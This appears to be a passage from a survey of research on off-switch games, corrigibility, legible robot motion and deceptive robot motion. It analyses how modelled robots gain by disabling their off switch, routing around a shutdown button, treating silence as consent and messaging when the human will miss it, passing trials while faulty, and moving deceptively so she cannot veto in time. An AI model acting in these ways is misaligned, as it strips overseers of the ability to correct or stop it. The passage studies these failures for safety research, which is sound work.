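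In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) work out a similar limit for a simulated robot arm that has just failed at a task. The arm can repair whatever it thinks went wrong, or ask a person first. The right repair carries a penalty of 1, choosing a wrong one adds 10, and asking a question adds 3. The person, simulated by a script, names the true cause 80 per cent of the time and a wrong one 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise gives an unhelpful reply. With these penalties, the arm should ask if its own diagnoses are right less than 59 per cent of the time. The limit rises to 82 per cent if the penalty for asking is 1 and falls to 24 per cent if it is 6. If the penalty is 10, the arm should never ask.

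Pathak and Krishna gave this choice to small open vision-language models. A fourfold change in the cost of a question had no clear effect on how often the models asked, and their stated confidence didn't predict whether they were right. The paper therefore recommends basing the decision on measured accuracy and stated costs rather than on the model's confidence.

### Waiting for a reply

Suppose each step of delay multiplies the payoff by 0.97, as if the opportunity had a 3 per cent chance of disappearing at each step. If a rational human replies after nine steps, waiting is worth 8 × 0.97⁹, or about 6.08, slightly more than the 6 from acting at once. If she replies after ten steps, waiting is worth 5.90, and the robot does better by acting first. A robot that is 95 per cent sure the action is good will wait only one step.

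The robot will accept a longer average wait when the delay is unpredictable than when it is fixed. If the human has the same chance of being available at every step, the robot will wait for her as long as that chance is above about 8.3 per cent, which means an average wait of up to 11 steps. She will sometimes answer quickly, and the gain from this outweighs the loss from the longest waits.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model AI agents whose human is available only some of the time. Each agent lacks a fact it needs, such as the longest delivery time a manager would accept. It can search old records, ask the human, or work on parts of the task that don't depend on the fact. In one example, the human is available half the time, and the penalty is 1 for each period of delay and 0.1 for each search. There is a 60 per cent chance that the records contain the fact,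 and if they do, each search has an even chance of finding it. An agent with no other work left should ask at once if the penalty for interrupting the human is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

Having other work to do can make an agent ask the human sooner, because it can work while it waits for her answer, whereas searching would delay the work. In another example from Wang and colleagues, the chance that she has to answer rises from 50 to 75 per cent when the agent has one extra unit of work. They therefore warn against judging agents only by how rarely they ask.

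Their agents cannot finish a task by guessing, so when the human is slow to answer, they search more but never act without the missing fact. The robot in the off-switch game can guess, and it has more reason to do so if it shares its human with other robots, because it may wait longer for an answer. Wang and colleagues calculate that if the human is available half the time and two agents are stuck, the one she answers second waits two extra periods on average.

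A designer also has to decide what the robot should do if the human doesn't reply in time. Suppose she misses the message with probability m. If the robot treats silence as a refusal, waiting for a rational human is worth 8(1 − m), and the robot bypasses her once m is above 25 per cent. If it treats silence as consent, waiting is worth 8 − 2m, which is never less than the value of bypassing her. The robot will then always send the message, and it will try to make sure she sees it because it gains from her answer.

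Treating silence as consent has a worse effect when the human is right only 70 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth 5 + m, where m is the chance that she misses the message, so the robot gains if she is more likely to miss it. Bypassing her is worth 5.5 with the earlier penalty of 0.5. Announcing the plan at an hour when she has a 90 per cent chance of missing the message is worth 5.9. The robot has then formally asked and avoids the penalty, but she will probably find out only afterwards.

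### Learning from another source

In the original off-switch game, the robot learns about U only from what the human does with the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation and write that a robot with another source of information might have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself whether to act.

Suppose the robot can consult a source that correctly identifies good and bad actions 95 per cent of the time, such as a model of the human's preferences built from her emails and past purchases. Suppose also that the source's errors are independent of hers.

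| What the robot does | Human right 70% of the time | Perfectly rational human |
|---|---|---|
| Bypasses her at once | 6 | 6 |
| Asks her and obeys | 5 | 8 |
| Asks her and, if she agrees, checks the source before acting | 5.29 | 7.6 |
| Disables the switch, consults the source and decides | 7.5 | 7.5 |

If the human is right 70 per cent of the time, the robot does best to disable the switch. If it leaves the switch working, it gains little from the source, because she will already have stopped many good actions. Her answer would not change the robot's decision, since the action is still 97 per cent likely to be good if the source favours it and she objects, and only 33 per cent likely to be good if the source counts against it and she approves.

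Neth finds the same thing in the hotel example. If 2 per cent of the owner's answers are misleading, an assistant that could hear her answer and still make the choice itself would make the booking regardless of what she said. It never expects to do worse by listening, but its listening gives her no control over the booking.

A rational human is a better source than the robot's model of her, so the robot still prefers to ask her if asking has no downside. But if it consults the model first and the result supports the action, her answer is worth only 0.13 to it, down from 2. Even a slight penalty for asking would then make it act alone.

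Whether this harms her depends on how accurate the source really is. The arm in Pathak and Krishna's simulation drops objects for reasons the camera hardly shows, and no image classifier identified the cause more than about 55 per cent of the time. A classifier that used the arm's force sensors was right 98.6 per cent of the time, more often than the scripted person. An arm with that classifier should rely on it even if asking the person carries no penalty, because following the person's wrong answers would do more harm than the classifier's rarer mistakes.

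That is a question of fact, and the simulation contains the right answer, but a person's goals are harder to check. If the robot thinks its source is right 95 per cent of the time and the true figure is 60 per cent, disabling the switch is worth only 4, less than the 5 from asking the unreliable human. The human could no longer correct the mistake, because the robot disabled the switch before it consulted the source.

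### When there is another round

Repeating the game can give a robot a reason to ignore a shutdown order, even from a perfectly rational human. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions, a and b. Each time, a is worth −1 to the human and b is worth +1, but the robot doesn't know this. In each round it can act, propose an action, do nothing, or switch itself off for good.

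The robot proposes a, and she tells it to shut down. If this were the only round, it would obey, because her answer shows that a is worth less than 0, the value of shutting down. But 99 rounds remain, and she has told it nothing about b. The robot therefore does nothing for the rest of the first round and proposes b in the second. If she approves, it can earn 1 in each of the remaining rounds.

Her order to shut down is ambiguous because, with only two answers available, she has to give it even if she only wants to reject a. A third answer, "wait", removes the ambiguity. It means that the robot should stay on but not do a, and a rational human gives it whenever another action is worth trying. If she orders a shutdown instead, the robot can conclude that nothing it might do is worth more than 0, so it has no reason to stay on.

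This repair relies on the robot believing that she never gives the order by mistake. Suppose the robot loses 0.1 by asking her to confirm, and could gain 1 in every remaining round if the order is a mistake. With one round left, it questions the order only if it thinks a mistake is more than 10 per cent likely, but with 99 rounds left that threshold falls to about 0.1 per cent.

In these examples the robot only stays on and asks again. It never carries out the action she rejected, so this is a much milder failure than overruling her. Staying on is still dangerous if she ordered the shutdown because the robot itself is faulty.

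Repetition can also make the robot more willing to ask. Suppose it can take the action from the running example in each of 100 rounds, and the action is worth the same every time. If the robot never sees the results, it will give up as much as 200 in value to ask her one question, because her answer improves all 100 decisions. If it does see the results, it can use the first round as an experiment on her, trying the action once and repeating it only if it went well. That is worth 6 + 99 × 8 = 798, compared with 800 for asking first, so the most it will give up to ask falls back to 2.

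If the robot cannot undo a bad first try, and the harm of 10 recurs in every round, the limit is 200 again. Neth's example of an irreversible action, taken from Russell, is a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A robot confident enough in such a plan may still go ahead without asking, and Neth points out that one such case could be catastrophic.

Long games also require the human to judge plans as well as single actions, and she is more likely to misjudge a long plan. If the robot asks about one step at a time, each answer is more reliable, but it must ask more questions as the game gets longer. Nayebi ranks deference above the task in games with many rounds too, and rewards the robot for keeping the switch usable.

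### Keeping away from the button

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers robots that may have the wrong payoff function. In his basic game, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 in half of all games and −50 in the other half. The human knows which kind of game it is and gives orders, which the robot treats as evidence about what is good for her. The robot's payoff function has a 10 per cent chance of containing a sign error that makes the robot count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. The robot does not know that such an error is possible.

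Faulty robots prefer the risky action in both kinds of game, so no order can change their choice. They cause the loss of 50 in 5 per cent of games, which lowers the human's average by 2.5. Since she can never get more than 2, her average is negative whatever she orders. Her average is −1.05 with the best possible orders, and it would be positive only if fewer than about 5.9 per cent of robots were faulty.

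The robot's uncertainty about her goals doesn't help, because it is not uncertain about the part that is wrong. Carey then adds a shutdown button, which she can use after the robot has chosen the risky action but before the harm occurs:

| Version of the game | What a faulty robot does | Average result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey a shutdown order | Ignores the order | Negative |
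| Its code forces it to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 is possible |
| Its code forces it to obey, but it can go around the button | Takes a route on which she cannot stop it | Negative |
| The robot also gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a working robot | 0 |

She can get 0.9 by always ordering the safe action and shutting down any robot that disobeys. This policy yields 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one.

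When the robot can go around the button, a very small incentive is enough to make it do so. The robot calculates that the risky action is good for the human, so it expects her to let it continue. But it also allows for a chance, below 1 per cent, that she will give a random order. Going around the button removes the risk of an accidental shutdown, and nothing in the robot's code forbids it.

This robot would obey every shutdown order it received, so a perfect record of obedience is weak evidence that a robot is safe. Judging its safety also requires knowing how often it avoided situations in which someone could have stopped it.

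A simple form of utility indifference gives the robot a reward for shutting down equal to what it would otherwise have expected. This stops the detour only if the detour leaves the robot worse off. Carey thinks a small gain from the detour is just as realistic, since the robot might find another use for the button's hardware.

Testing the robot beforehand can also fail. Under one proposal, the robot follows the human's orders for a trial period and acts independently afterwards only if its model predicted those orders well. Carey's counterexample is a robot whose software records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts her orders perfectly, passes the test, and then performs the bad action every time. He would prefer a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even if the rest of the software is wrong.

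### Learning when to ask

In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the robot learns when to ask the human through practice with her. At each step, a fixed, pretrained system proposes an action. The robot either carries it out or asks, and at the same moment the human chooses whether to trust the robot or oversee it. She can change or stop the action only if the robot asks while she is overseeing. The paper excludes overrides when the robot acts without asking, in order to study what would make it ask voluntarily.

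By the main theorem, if a robot raises its own expected payoff by switching from asking to acting in one situation, the switch cannot lower the human's expected payoff. The theorem assumes a Markov potential game, in which a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as either player's payoff when that player alone changes policy. It also assumes that the part of the human's payoff outside the potential does not fall when the robot stops asking, which is called the "ask-burden" assumption.

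The proof is that if the robot gains by acting alone, the potential rises by the same amount. The human's payoff then rises by that amount plus the change in her separate part, which by assumption is not negative.

The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the robot and the human the same payoff. The theorem is then true by definition, because the human gains whatever the robot gains. When the payoffs differ, the ask-burden assumption can fail if the human benefits from being consulted in a way that the robot's payoff doesn't include.

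The theorem does not protect the human from Carey's faulty robot, which expects to gain 54 from an action that leaves the human 50 worse off. A weaker version lets the two players' payoffs differ by up to δ and guarantees that the human gains whenever the robot gains more than 2δ. The payoffs here differ by 104, so δ would have to be at least 104, and the guarantee would apply only to gains above 208, which is more than this robot ever expects. In another version, each player's reward may differ from a common one by up to κ at every step, and the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.97, that limit is about 133κ.

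Stronger results hold when the designers write the shared payoff themselves. This payoff penalises any action on a list of unsafe ones and subtracts a little for each question and each act of oversight. If the players can avoid every unsafe action, some pair of policies does so with the least possible oversight. To use this result, designers have to know which actions are unsafe in every situation, but the off-switch game was meant for cases in which nobody can write down what the human wants.

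The paper also gives a formula for how large the penalty must be to make unsafe policies unattractive. The proof counts the penalty in full however late the unsafe action comes, even though the game discounts later payoffs. With a discount factor of 0.97, a penalty 100 steps away has less than 5 per cent of its full weight. The formula can therefore set the penalty too low if the players must begin oversight, which lowers their payoffs, long before the danger arrives.

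A further result puts an upper limit on how much worse the robot does at its task under oversight, provided that whatever the human substitutes for the robot's plan is nearly as good. If she can only shut the robot down, then shutting down must be nearly as good as continuing for the limit to apply.

In the first of two experiments, a robot had learned a route across a grid before patches of lava appeared. The simulated human could recognise danger but could correct the robot only by choosing a safe move at random. With training, unsafe moves fell from about 15 per cent to none, and the players intervened 28 per cent of the time, down from about half.

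The other experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant operates software for someone. In one, a user wants party guests to have access to a smart lock from 8 PM but doesn't say when the access should end. An assistant that never asks scores −32 on average, and one that asks at every step scores about −18. An assistant that asks only at the two points where the instructions are unclear scores above zero. After training, the assistant asked at more than 99 per cent of the risky points and about 4 per cent of the safe ones.

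The assistant learned this from penalties at the risky points, and another language model had decided how likely each harm was. A language model trained on the same payoff played the human, and it learned to oversee almost exactly when the assistant asked. A real overseer might be busy or asleep at those moments, and in this game, asking when she isn't overseeing has the same result as not asking.

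## Teaching through action: block building and readable robot motion

A robot can learn what a human wants by watching what she does, without asking her anything. In the file deletion game, the robot's question carried information because the robot asked only in some situations. When a human and a robot work together over several steps, any action by either can carry information in the same way. How the robot interprets her actions affects whether she can correct its mistakes, and how it moves affects whether she can see a mistake coming in time to stop it.

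### Cooking with a robot that expects the wrong meal

An action is pedagogic if the person chooses it partly to teach whoever is watching. A pragmatic observer interprets her actions on the assumption that she is doing this, while a literal observer assumes that she is simply doing the task.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a kitchen game called ChefWorld. A human wants soup but cannot or will not tell the robot, which believes she wants salad. Both recipes use tomatoes and bread, but only the salad needs spinach. In the second turn, she waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe, so it doesn't see the wait as a correction, and the two fail to make the soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that if she wanted salad, she would have added spinach to make this clear, so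 it concludes that she wants soup.

In the formal model, Q(a; θ) is the payoff the pair can expect if her goal is θ and she takes action a, given what the robot believes at that point. She is noisily rational, so she chooses a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(a; θ)), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. After seeing her action, the robot multiplies the probability it gave each goal by the probability that she would take that action with that goal, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

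The value of her action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot needs to know how she chooses to interpret it correctly. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the game and, at each step, look for a rule for her choices and a rule for the robot's interpretations that are consistent with each other.

With four recipes and β = 5, the pair cooks the right meal 97 per cent of the time. When a literal robot is paired with a human who ignores what the robot might infer, they succeed 46 per cent of the time. The gap combines the effects of the human's teaching and how the robot interprets it. At β = 1, the human makes so many mistakes that the success rates fall to 29 and 24 per cent, respectively.

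More than one code may work for a person choosing actions and a robot interpreting them. If the person can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object, "blue means red" works as well as "blue means blue", provided the person and the robot use the same code. Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on the more natural code, but their model does not explain how.

### Two blocks left to place

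Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a simpler game that shows exactly how a literal robot can leave a human unable to correct it. The two players have stacked one block on another, and each has one more block to place. The human goes first. A block can go at the side or on top. She wants either a low shape, which needs both blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct placement adds 1 to their shared payoff and each wrong one subtracts 1:

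| Human places | Robot places | Payoff if she wants the low shape | Payoff if she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

Let b be the robot's initial belief that she wants the low shape. A literal robot expects her to place her block as she would if she were building alone. For the low shape she would always choose the side. For the tall shape she could start with either placement, so she would choose the side half the time. If she does choose the side, Bayes' rule gives

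P(low | side) = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the most the robot's belief can rise, because the calculation assumes that she never makes a mistake. If she might make one, a block at the side is weaker evidence.

With p as the new belief, the robot expects 2p from placing its own block at the side now and 2(1 − p) from placing it on top. It therefore chooses the side only if p is above one half, which requires b to be above one third.

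Suppose b is 20 per cent. If she puts her block at the side, the robot's belief in the low shape rises to only 33 per cent, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot is sure that she wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. Given its own assumptions, the robot updates its belief correctly after her move, but it builds the tall shape whatever she does.

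A pragmatic robot assumes that the human takes its response into account when she chooses her move. If she wants the low shape, she has to start at the side. If she wants the tall shape, she can start either way, so she can avoid confusion by starting on top. A robot that expects this becomes certain that she wants the low shape when she places a block at the side, for any initial belief b above zero. This is also the only way to match first moves to goals that earns 2 for both goals. The low shape requires the robot to answer a side block with another side block, so a human who wants the tall shape has to start on top.

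Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derive the code by imagining a human who teaches a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. Let x be the chance that this robot chooses the side after she does, and y the chance that it chooses the top after she does. If she wants the low shape, starting at the side is worth 2x to her and starting on top is worth −2y, so she prefers the side. If she wants the tall shape, starting at the side is worth 2(1 − x) and starting on top is worth 2(1 − y). The literal robot is less uncertain after seeing a block on top, so y is smaller than x and she prefers the top. The pragmatic robot then treats the human as this teacher.

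The derivation is weak when b is below one third, because her preference then fades as the literal robot becomes more reliable. If that robot never makes a mistake, x and y are both zero and she has no reason to prefer either start. With b at 20 per cent and the robot's own β at 10, the difference is worth only about 0.0025 to her. A perfectly rational human would still act on it, but a real person would not notice. People seem more likely to find the code by asking which start would be clearer. The paper likens the code to a Schelling focal point, a choice that people make in common without having agreed on it, such as meeting at noon.

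### Separate signals at no cost

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an optimal policy pair whenever a game meets two conditions. First, none of the teacher's best actions for one goal can be among her best actions for any other, so that her action signals the goal. Second, the pair must still be able to do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The robot then knows the goal after a single step, however long the game lasts. A computer can check both conditions quickly, while the equilibrium in ChefWorld becomes too hard to calculate in large games.

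Both conditions can easily fail. With three possible shapes and only two placements, at least two shapes must share a signal. Signalling may also take effort. Suppose the human wants the low shape 20 per cent of the time, and signals the tall shape by lifting a block to the top, which reduces the payoff by 0.5. The average payoff is then 2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6. It would also be 1.6 if she always placed her block at the side and the robot always completed the tall shape. If lifting took any more effort, this second pair of strategies would be optimal, and she could never get the low shape. The payoff includes the effort of signalling but places no value on her ability to correct the robot.

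The paper calls its pragmatic robot corrigible because the human can steer it to any goal from any initial belief. This sense of corrigible doesn't cover accepting shutdown, since the game has no off switch. But if her hand slips and the block lands at the side, the robot becomes certain that she wants the low shape and has no reason to ask before building it. Allowing for mistakes makes the robot more cautious. With b at 20 per cent, the robot's β at 1 and hers at 5, a block at the side raises its belief in the low shape to 71 per cent instead of 100.

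### People who do not teach

The pragmatic robot can misread a person who is not trying to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is safer to assume that people teach or that they don't. They prove that in any game with a common payoff, the four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. A human who teaches and a pragmatic robot.
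2. A human who teaches and a literal robot.
3. A human who doesn't teach and a literal robot.
4. A human who doesn't teach and a pragmatic robot.

The proof has three steps. The pragmatic robot's policy is a best response to a teacher, so the first pair does at least as well as the second. The teacher adapts to the literal robot, so the second does at least as well as the third. The literal robot's policy is a best response to someone who doesn't teach, so the third does at least as well as the fourth.

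It follows that mistaking a non-teacher for a teacher is never better than the reverse mistake. But a designer chooses the robot and has to take people as they are, so the choice depends on how much pragmatic reading gains with teachers and loses with everyone else. The ranking does not settle this. In the block game, the average payoffs for three values of b, if b is also how often she really wants the low shape, are:

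| Pair | b = 5% | b = 20% | b = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, pragmatic robot | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Teacher, literal robot | 1.90 | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| Non-teacher, literal robot | 1.90 | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| Non-teacher, pragmatic robot | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.30 |

At 5 per cent, the pragmatic robot is the better choice only if more than 89 per cent of people teach. The threshold falls to half of people at 20 per cent and to about one in seven at 30 per cent.

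Milli and Dragan also used Mark Ho and colleagues' data from 60 people. Each person moved through a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points. Some participants played only for their own points. Others knew that a learner would watch their moves and that they would get the learner's points as a bonus. The robot had to work out from the moves which colours were safe. As expected, the literal robot did better with people who were just playing. It also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, but that difference was not statistically significant.

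The model of teaching fitted real teachers poorly. Only 70 per cent of them behaved more like the model teacher than like someone who was just playing. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, but it still beat the literal robot. So real people must also depart from the model in other ways, which the paper does not identify.

A model that predicted the teachers' moves much better did not help the robot either. The paper gives a small example of how this can happen. One model makes nine observed actions four times as likely as another does, yet gives the true goals behind them a lower joint probability, 1/8 against 4/27. (The paper prints the second figure as 8/81, which would reverse the result, but its own tables give 4/27.)

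Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that pragmatic reading makes a robot more responsive to the human even when its model of her is wrong. The block game supports them when the robot's initial belief is also wrong. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she wants the low shape, but she actually wants it 80 per cent of the time. The literal robot always builds the tall shape and earns 0.4 on average. The pragmatic robot earns 1.8 with a human who doesn't teach and 2 with one who does. She can also learn from the pragmatic robot's mistakes. If it builds the low shape when she wanted the tall one, she can start on top next time, but nothing she does will change what the literal robot builds.

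This is a good reason to prefer pragmatic reading when nobody trusts the robot's initial beliefs, which is the usual worry about shutdown. But the reply relies on a small game tested only in simulation, while the evidence against pragmatic reading comes from data on people. Milli and Dragan suggest instead building simpler robots that people find easier to teach.

A person can also inform a robot well without meaning to. Chan and colleagues describe someone who repeats an option if it has just produced a reward and switches if it hasn't. On her own, she never settles on the best option. But a robot that makes the final choice can tell from each of her requests whether the last option produced a reward. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can then do as well as the best possible learner who sees every reward.

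### Legible and predictable motion

With the roles reversed, the robot acts and the human has to work out its goal. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people tend to confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and correctly. A hand that reaches straight for one of two neighbouring objects moves predictably, but for much of the way an observer can't tell which object it will take. If the hand first swings away from the other object, its motion is less predictable but more legible.

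Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turn both properties into scores. The observer expects the robot to keep some cost C low, such as the length of its path. The predictability of a whole path is exp(−C). For legibility, let S be the starting point, Q the point the hand has reached, and V_G(Q) the lowest cost of getting from Q to goal G. The observer's belief in G is then

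P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

The observer considers a goal more likely if the path so far would be an efficient way of reaching it. The legibility score is the average probability she gives to the true goal along the path, with more weight on the early part.

To test the scores, the researchers recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm. Some viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Legible paths scored 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73 on a scale that rewarded early correct answers. Random guessing would score 2.5. Other viewers rated how well each motion matched what they had expected. The predictable paths matched expectations better for the dot and the human arm, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the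 object, each described a different path. The effects were small, partly because observers disagree about what counts as efficient for an unfamiliar machine.

The legibility score can keep rising as a path swings further out, but real observers eventually become confused. In a second study, the researchers showed people the first half of a path and asked where the robot was going. People were more confident and more often right with a moderate swing than with either a direct path or an extreme one. With the extreme swing, they were more inclined to think the robot was going for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient the path can be. With three objects in a row, the direct path to the middle one is the most legible, because any swing would point to one of the others.

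### Seeing a wrong reach in time

Legible motion matters for shutdown because a person has to recognise a mistake before she can stop it. Suppose two cups stand 40 centimetres in front of a robot's hand, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 centimetres to the right. The human wants the left cup, but the robot wrongly believes she wants the right one. Its hand moves at 10 centimetres per second.

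She starts with no idea which cup the robot will take, and she expects it to prefer short paths, with a penalty of 0.25 per centimetre. Both cups are equally far from the starting point, so the formula reduces to a comparison of distances. If the hand is d centimetres closer to the right-hand cup than to the left-hand one, the odds that it is going for the right-hand cup are exp(0.25d) to 1. She will press the switch once she is 80 per cent sure, which happens when d reaches about 5.5 centimetres.

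The direct path runs straight to the cup on the right. The legible path first goes diagonally, 10 centimetres forward and 10 to the right, then straight ahead.

| | Direct path | Legible path |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 41.2 cm | 44.1 cm |
| She is 80% sure after | 2.3 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| Time left before the hand arrives | 1.8 seconds | 3.1 seconds |

If she needs two seconds to react and press the switch, she can stop the hand on the legible path but not on the direct one. The robot only has to make its goal clear, which it can do without suspecting that it is wrong.

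A robot that shares her payoff will accept the longer path only if it sees some chance that she will need to stop it. Taking the direct path amounts to bypassing her, because she can't react in time, and taking the legible path amounts to waiting for her answer. With the odds and stakes of the running example, Δ is 2, so the robot will give up at most 2 to make its motion legible.

If each second is worth 1, the longer path reduces the payoff by 0.29. The robot takes that path only if it thinks the chance of having the wrong cup is above 2.9 per cent. A more confident robot goes straight for the cup, so if it is wrong, she will find out too late, even though it isn't trying to evade her.

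The robot may also prefer the direct path because it doubts her judgement. With the human who is right only 70 per cent of the time, it would avoid the legible path even if the two paths were equally long. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the same mathematics to deceptive motion, which hides the robot's goal, and *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) covers paths that are legible to some observers and not to others.

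### Do people use what they can see?

In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested legible motion in a system that helps people with motor impairments control a robot arm. The user steers with a joystick while the robot guesses which object she wants and helps her reach it, so its motion reveals its belief about her goal. At each moment the robot weighs progress against legibility, which it measures by how much better its movement fits the guessed object than the object most easily confused with it.

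In a simulation with 20 participants, the researchers paused each trial halfway and asked which object the robot had inferred as the goal. With ordinary assistance, people answered correctly in 54 per cent of trials, hardly better than chance with two objects. They were right in 96 per cent of trials with moderate legibility and 99 per cent with strong legibility, though some found the strong version too assertive. In a second study, 15 people used a real robot arm. Legible motion reduced their joystick effort by 27 per cent but made the task take 12 per cent longer.

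Liu and colleagues did not test the cases that matter most for correction, in which the robot is confident but wrong. In their simulation, the user's share of control falls from 60 to as little as 20 per cent as the robot grows more confident and gets closer to the object. She may therefore see the robot's mistake clearly just when her joystick has the least effect. If she lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely, as if she had agreed.

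In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured corrections directly. Sixty people each watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes and could push the arm towards the correct hole at any time. The arm's planned movements were right in either 25 or 75 per cent of trials, and its paths were legible, predictable or deliberately misleading. The researchers found no evidence that legible paths brought earlier or more accurate corrections, though they had expected both. When the arm was right in 75 per cent of trials, people stepped in with about 16 per cent of a legible path remaining, compared with 14 per cent of a predictable one.

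The robot's record mattered more. People missed 11 per cent of the necessary corrections with the worse robot and 3 per cent with the better one, perhaps because they held the better robot to a higher standard. With only ten people in each condition, the study could have missed a modest benefit from legibility. People also had little reason to hurry, because they believed their pay depended on how many shapes ended up in the right place, and a late push earned as much as an early one. An emergency stop, by contrast, may be useless if it comes late.

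A legible path also doesn't help someone who isn't watching. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion in Hallway Navigation* (2026) compares robots that signal their destination with robots that signal which side they will pass a person on. It reports that the effect of legible motion depends on both what the robot signals and whether the person is distracted. A robot that relies on its path to warn the human therefore also needs to estimate whether she is looking.

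## Robots that mislead or steer people

The model used to make a robot's motion legible predicts which goal an observer will infer from each part of a path. A robot can also use it to pick a path that suggests the wrong goal. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014) used the model this way in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*.

### A path towards the wrong cup

A deceptive path keeps the probability that the observer gives to the true goal as low as possible over the whole movement:

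minimise ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) dt

When there are two possible goals, this is the same as making the decoy, the false goal, look as likely as possible. The hand swings towards the decoy and turns late to its real target.

The longer version, *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015), reports seven user studies. In the first, six people drew misleading paths for a moving dot, and in 67 per cent of cases they exaggerated the dot's movement towards a decoy, as in the paths the formula produces. Less often, they alternated between the goals or stayed midway between them. In a later study, 313 people each watched a clip of one of the three strategies. The exaggerated path misled them most, followed by the midway path. Many viewers of the midway path were sure the dot was heading for one of the goals, though it was moving straight between them.

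Twelve people then played a game in which they had to grab a bottle before a robot arm reached it. After one deceptive reach, they rated the robot as a better opponent and trusted it less. Five of them didn't think it had misled them on purpose, and three of those five thought the arm had to move that way. Someone who thinks a misleading movement was mechanically necessary has little reason to watch the robot more closely next time.

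If a robot always points at the decoy, people soon learn to expect the other goal. In a study with 51 people and six rounds, the most effective strategy was to mislead in the first round and then choose at random between misleading paths and legible ones, which make the real goal clear. People kept believing the robot because it was sometimes honest. A record of mostly legible motion is therefore weak evidence that the next movement will be honest.

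In these games, the robot gains exactly when the person guesses wrong. A robot that shares the person's payoff gains from misleading her only if it thinks her veto does more harm than good. In the legibility example with two cups, she presses the switch once she is 80 per cent sure that the robot's hand is going for the wrong one. The robot could mislead her by moving its hand diagonally to the left, then straight ahead, and crossing to the right-hand cup over the last 10 centimetres of depth. Just before the hand turns, she is 96 per cent sure that it is going for the left-hand cup. By the time she is 80 per cent sure that it is going for the right-hand cup, she has 0.8 seconds left, compared with 1.8 seconds on the direct path.

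If she needs 1.5 seconds to react, the direct path gives her time to answer and the misleading path does not. With the human who is right 70 per cent of the time, bypassing her is worth 6 to the robot and letting her answer is worth 5, so the robot gains 1 by misleading her. But the misleading path takes 1.5 seconds longer, so the robot benefits overall only if each extra second loses it less than about 0.65. If she needed two seconds to react, she couldn't answer in time on the direct path either, and the robot would have no reason to mislead her.

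### When a wrong impression counts as deception

Ward, Everitt and colleagues (2023) give a formal definition of deception. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it, a robot deceives a human about a proposition if:

1. the robot intentionally causes her decision;
2. she believes the proposition, and it is false;
3. the robot does not believe it.

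The definition reads beliefs and intentions from behaviour. She believes a proposition if she acts as though she had observed that it was true, and would have acted differently had she observed that it was false. The robot intentionally causes her decision if that decision is its reason for acting as it does. If the decision were certain anyway, the robot would be willing to act differently. (*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) works out this account of intention, and corrects an earlier one under which an agent could intend outcomes it had no influence over.)

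Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and can defend or retreat. It gets 2 points if its opponent doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the opponent attacks only if it retreats. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending, but would get only 1 by honestly retreating, because the opponent would attack. If it knew no attack would come, it would retreat and get 3, so it defends to prevent the attack. The opponent acts as though the signaller were strong, so a weak signaller has deceived it.

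The opponent here knows the signaller's policy and correctly believes that 10 per cent of signallers who defend are weak. Emmons and colleagues call it interference rather than deception when a human's beliefs remain calibrated in this way. The same behaviour can therefore count as deception under one standard but not the other.

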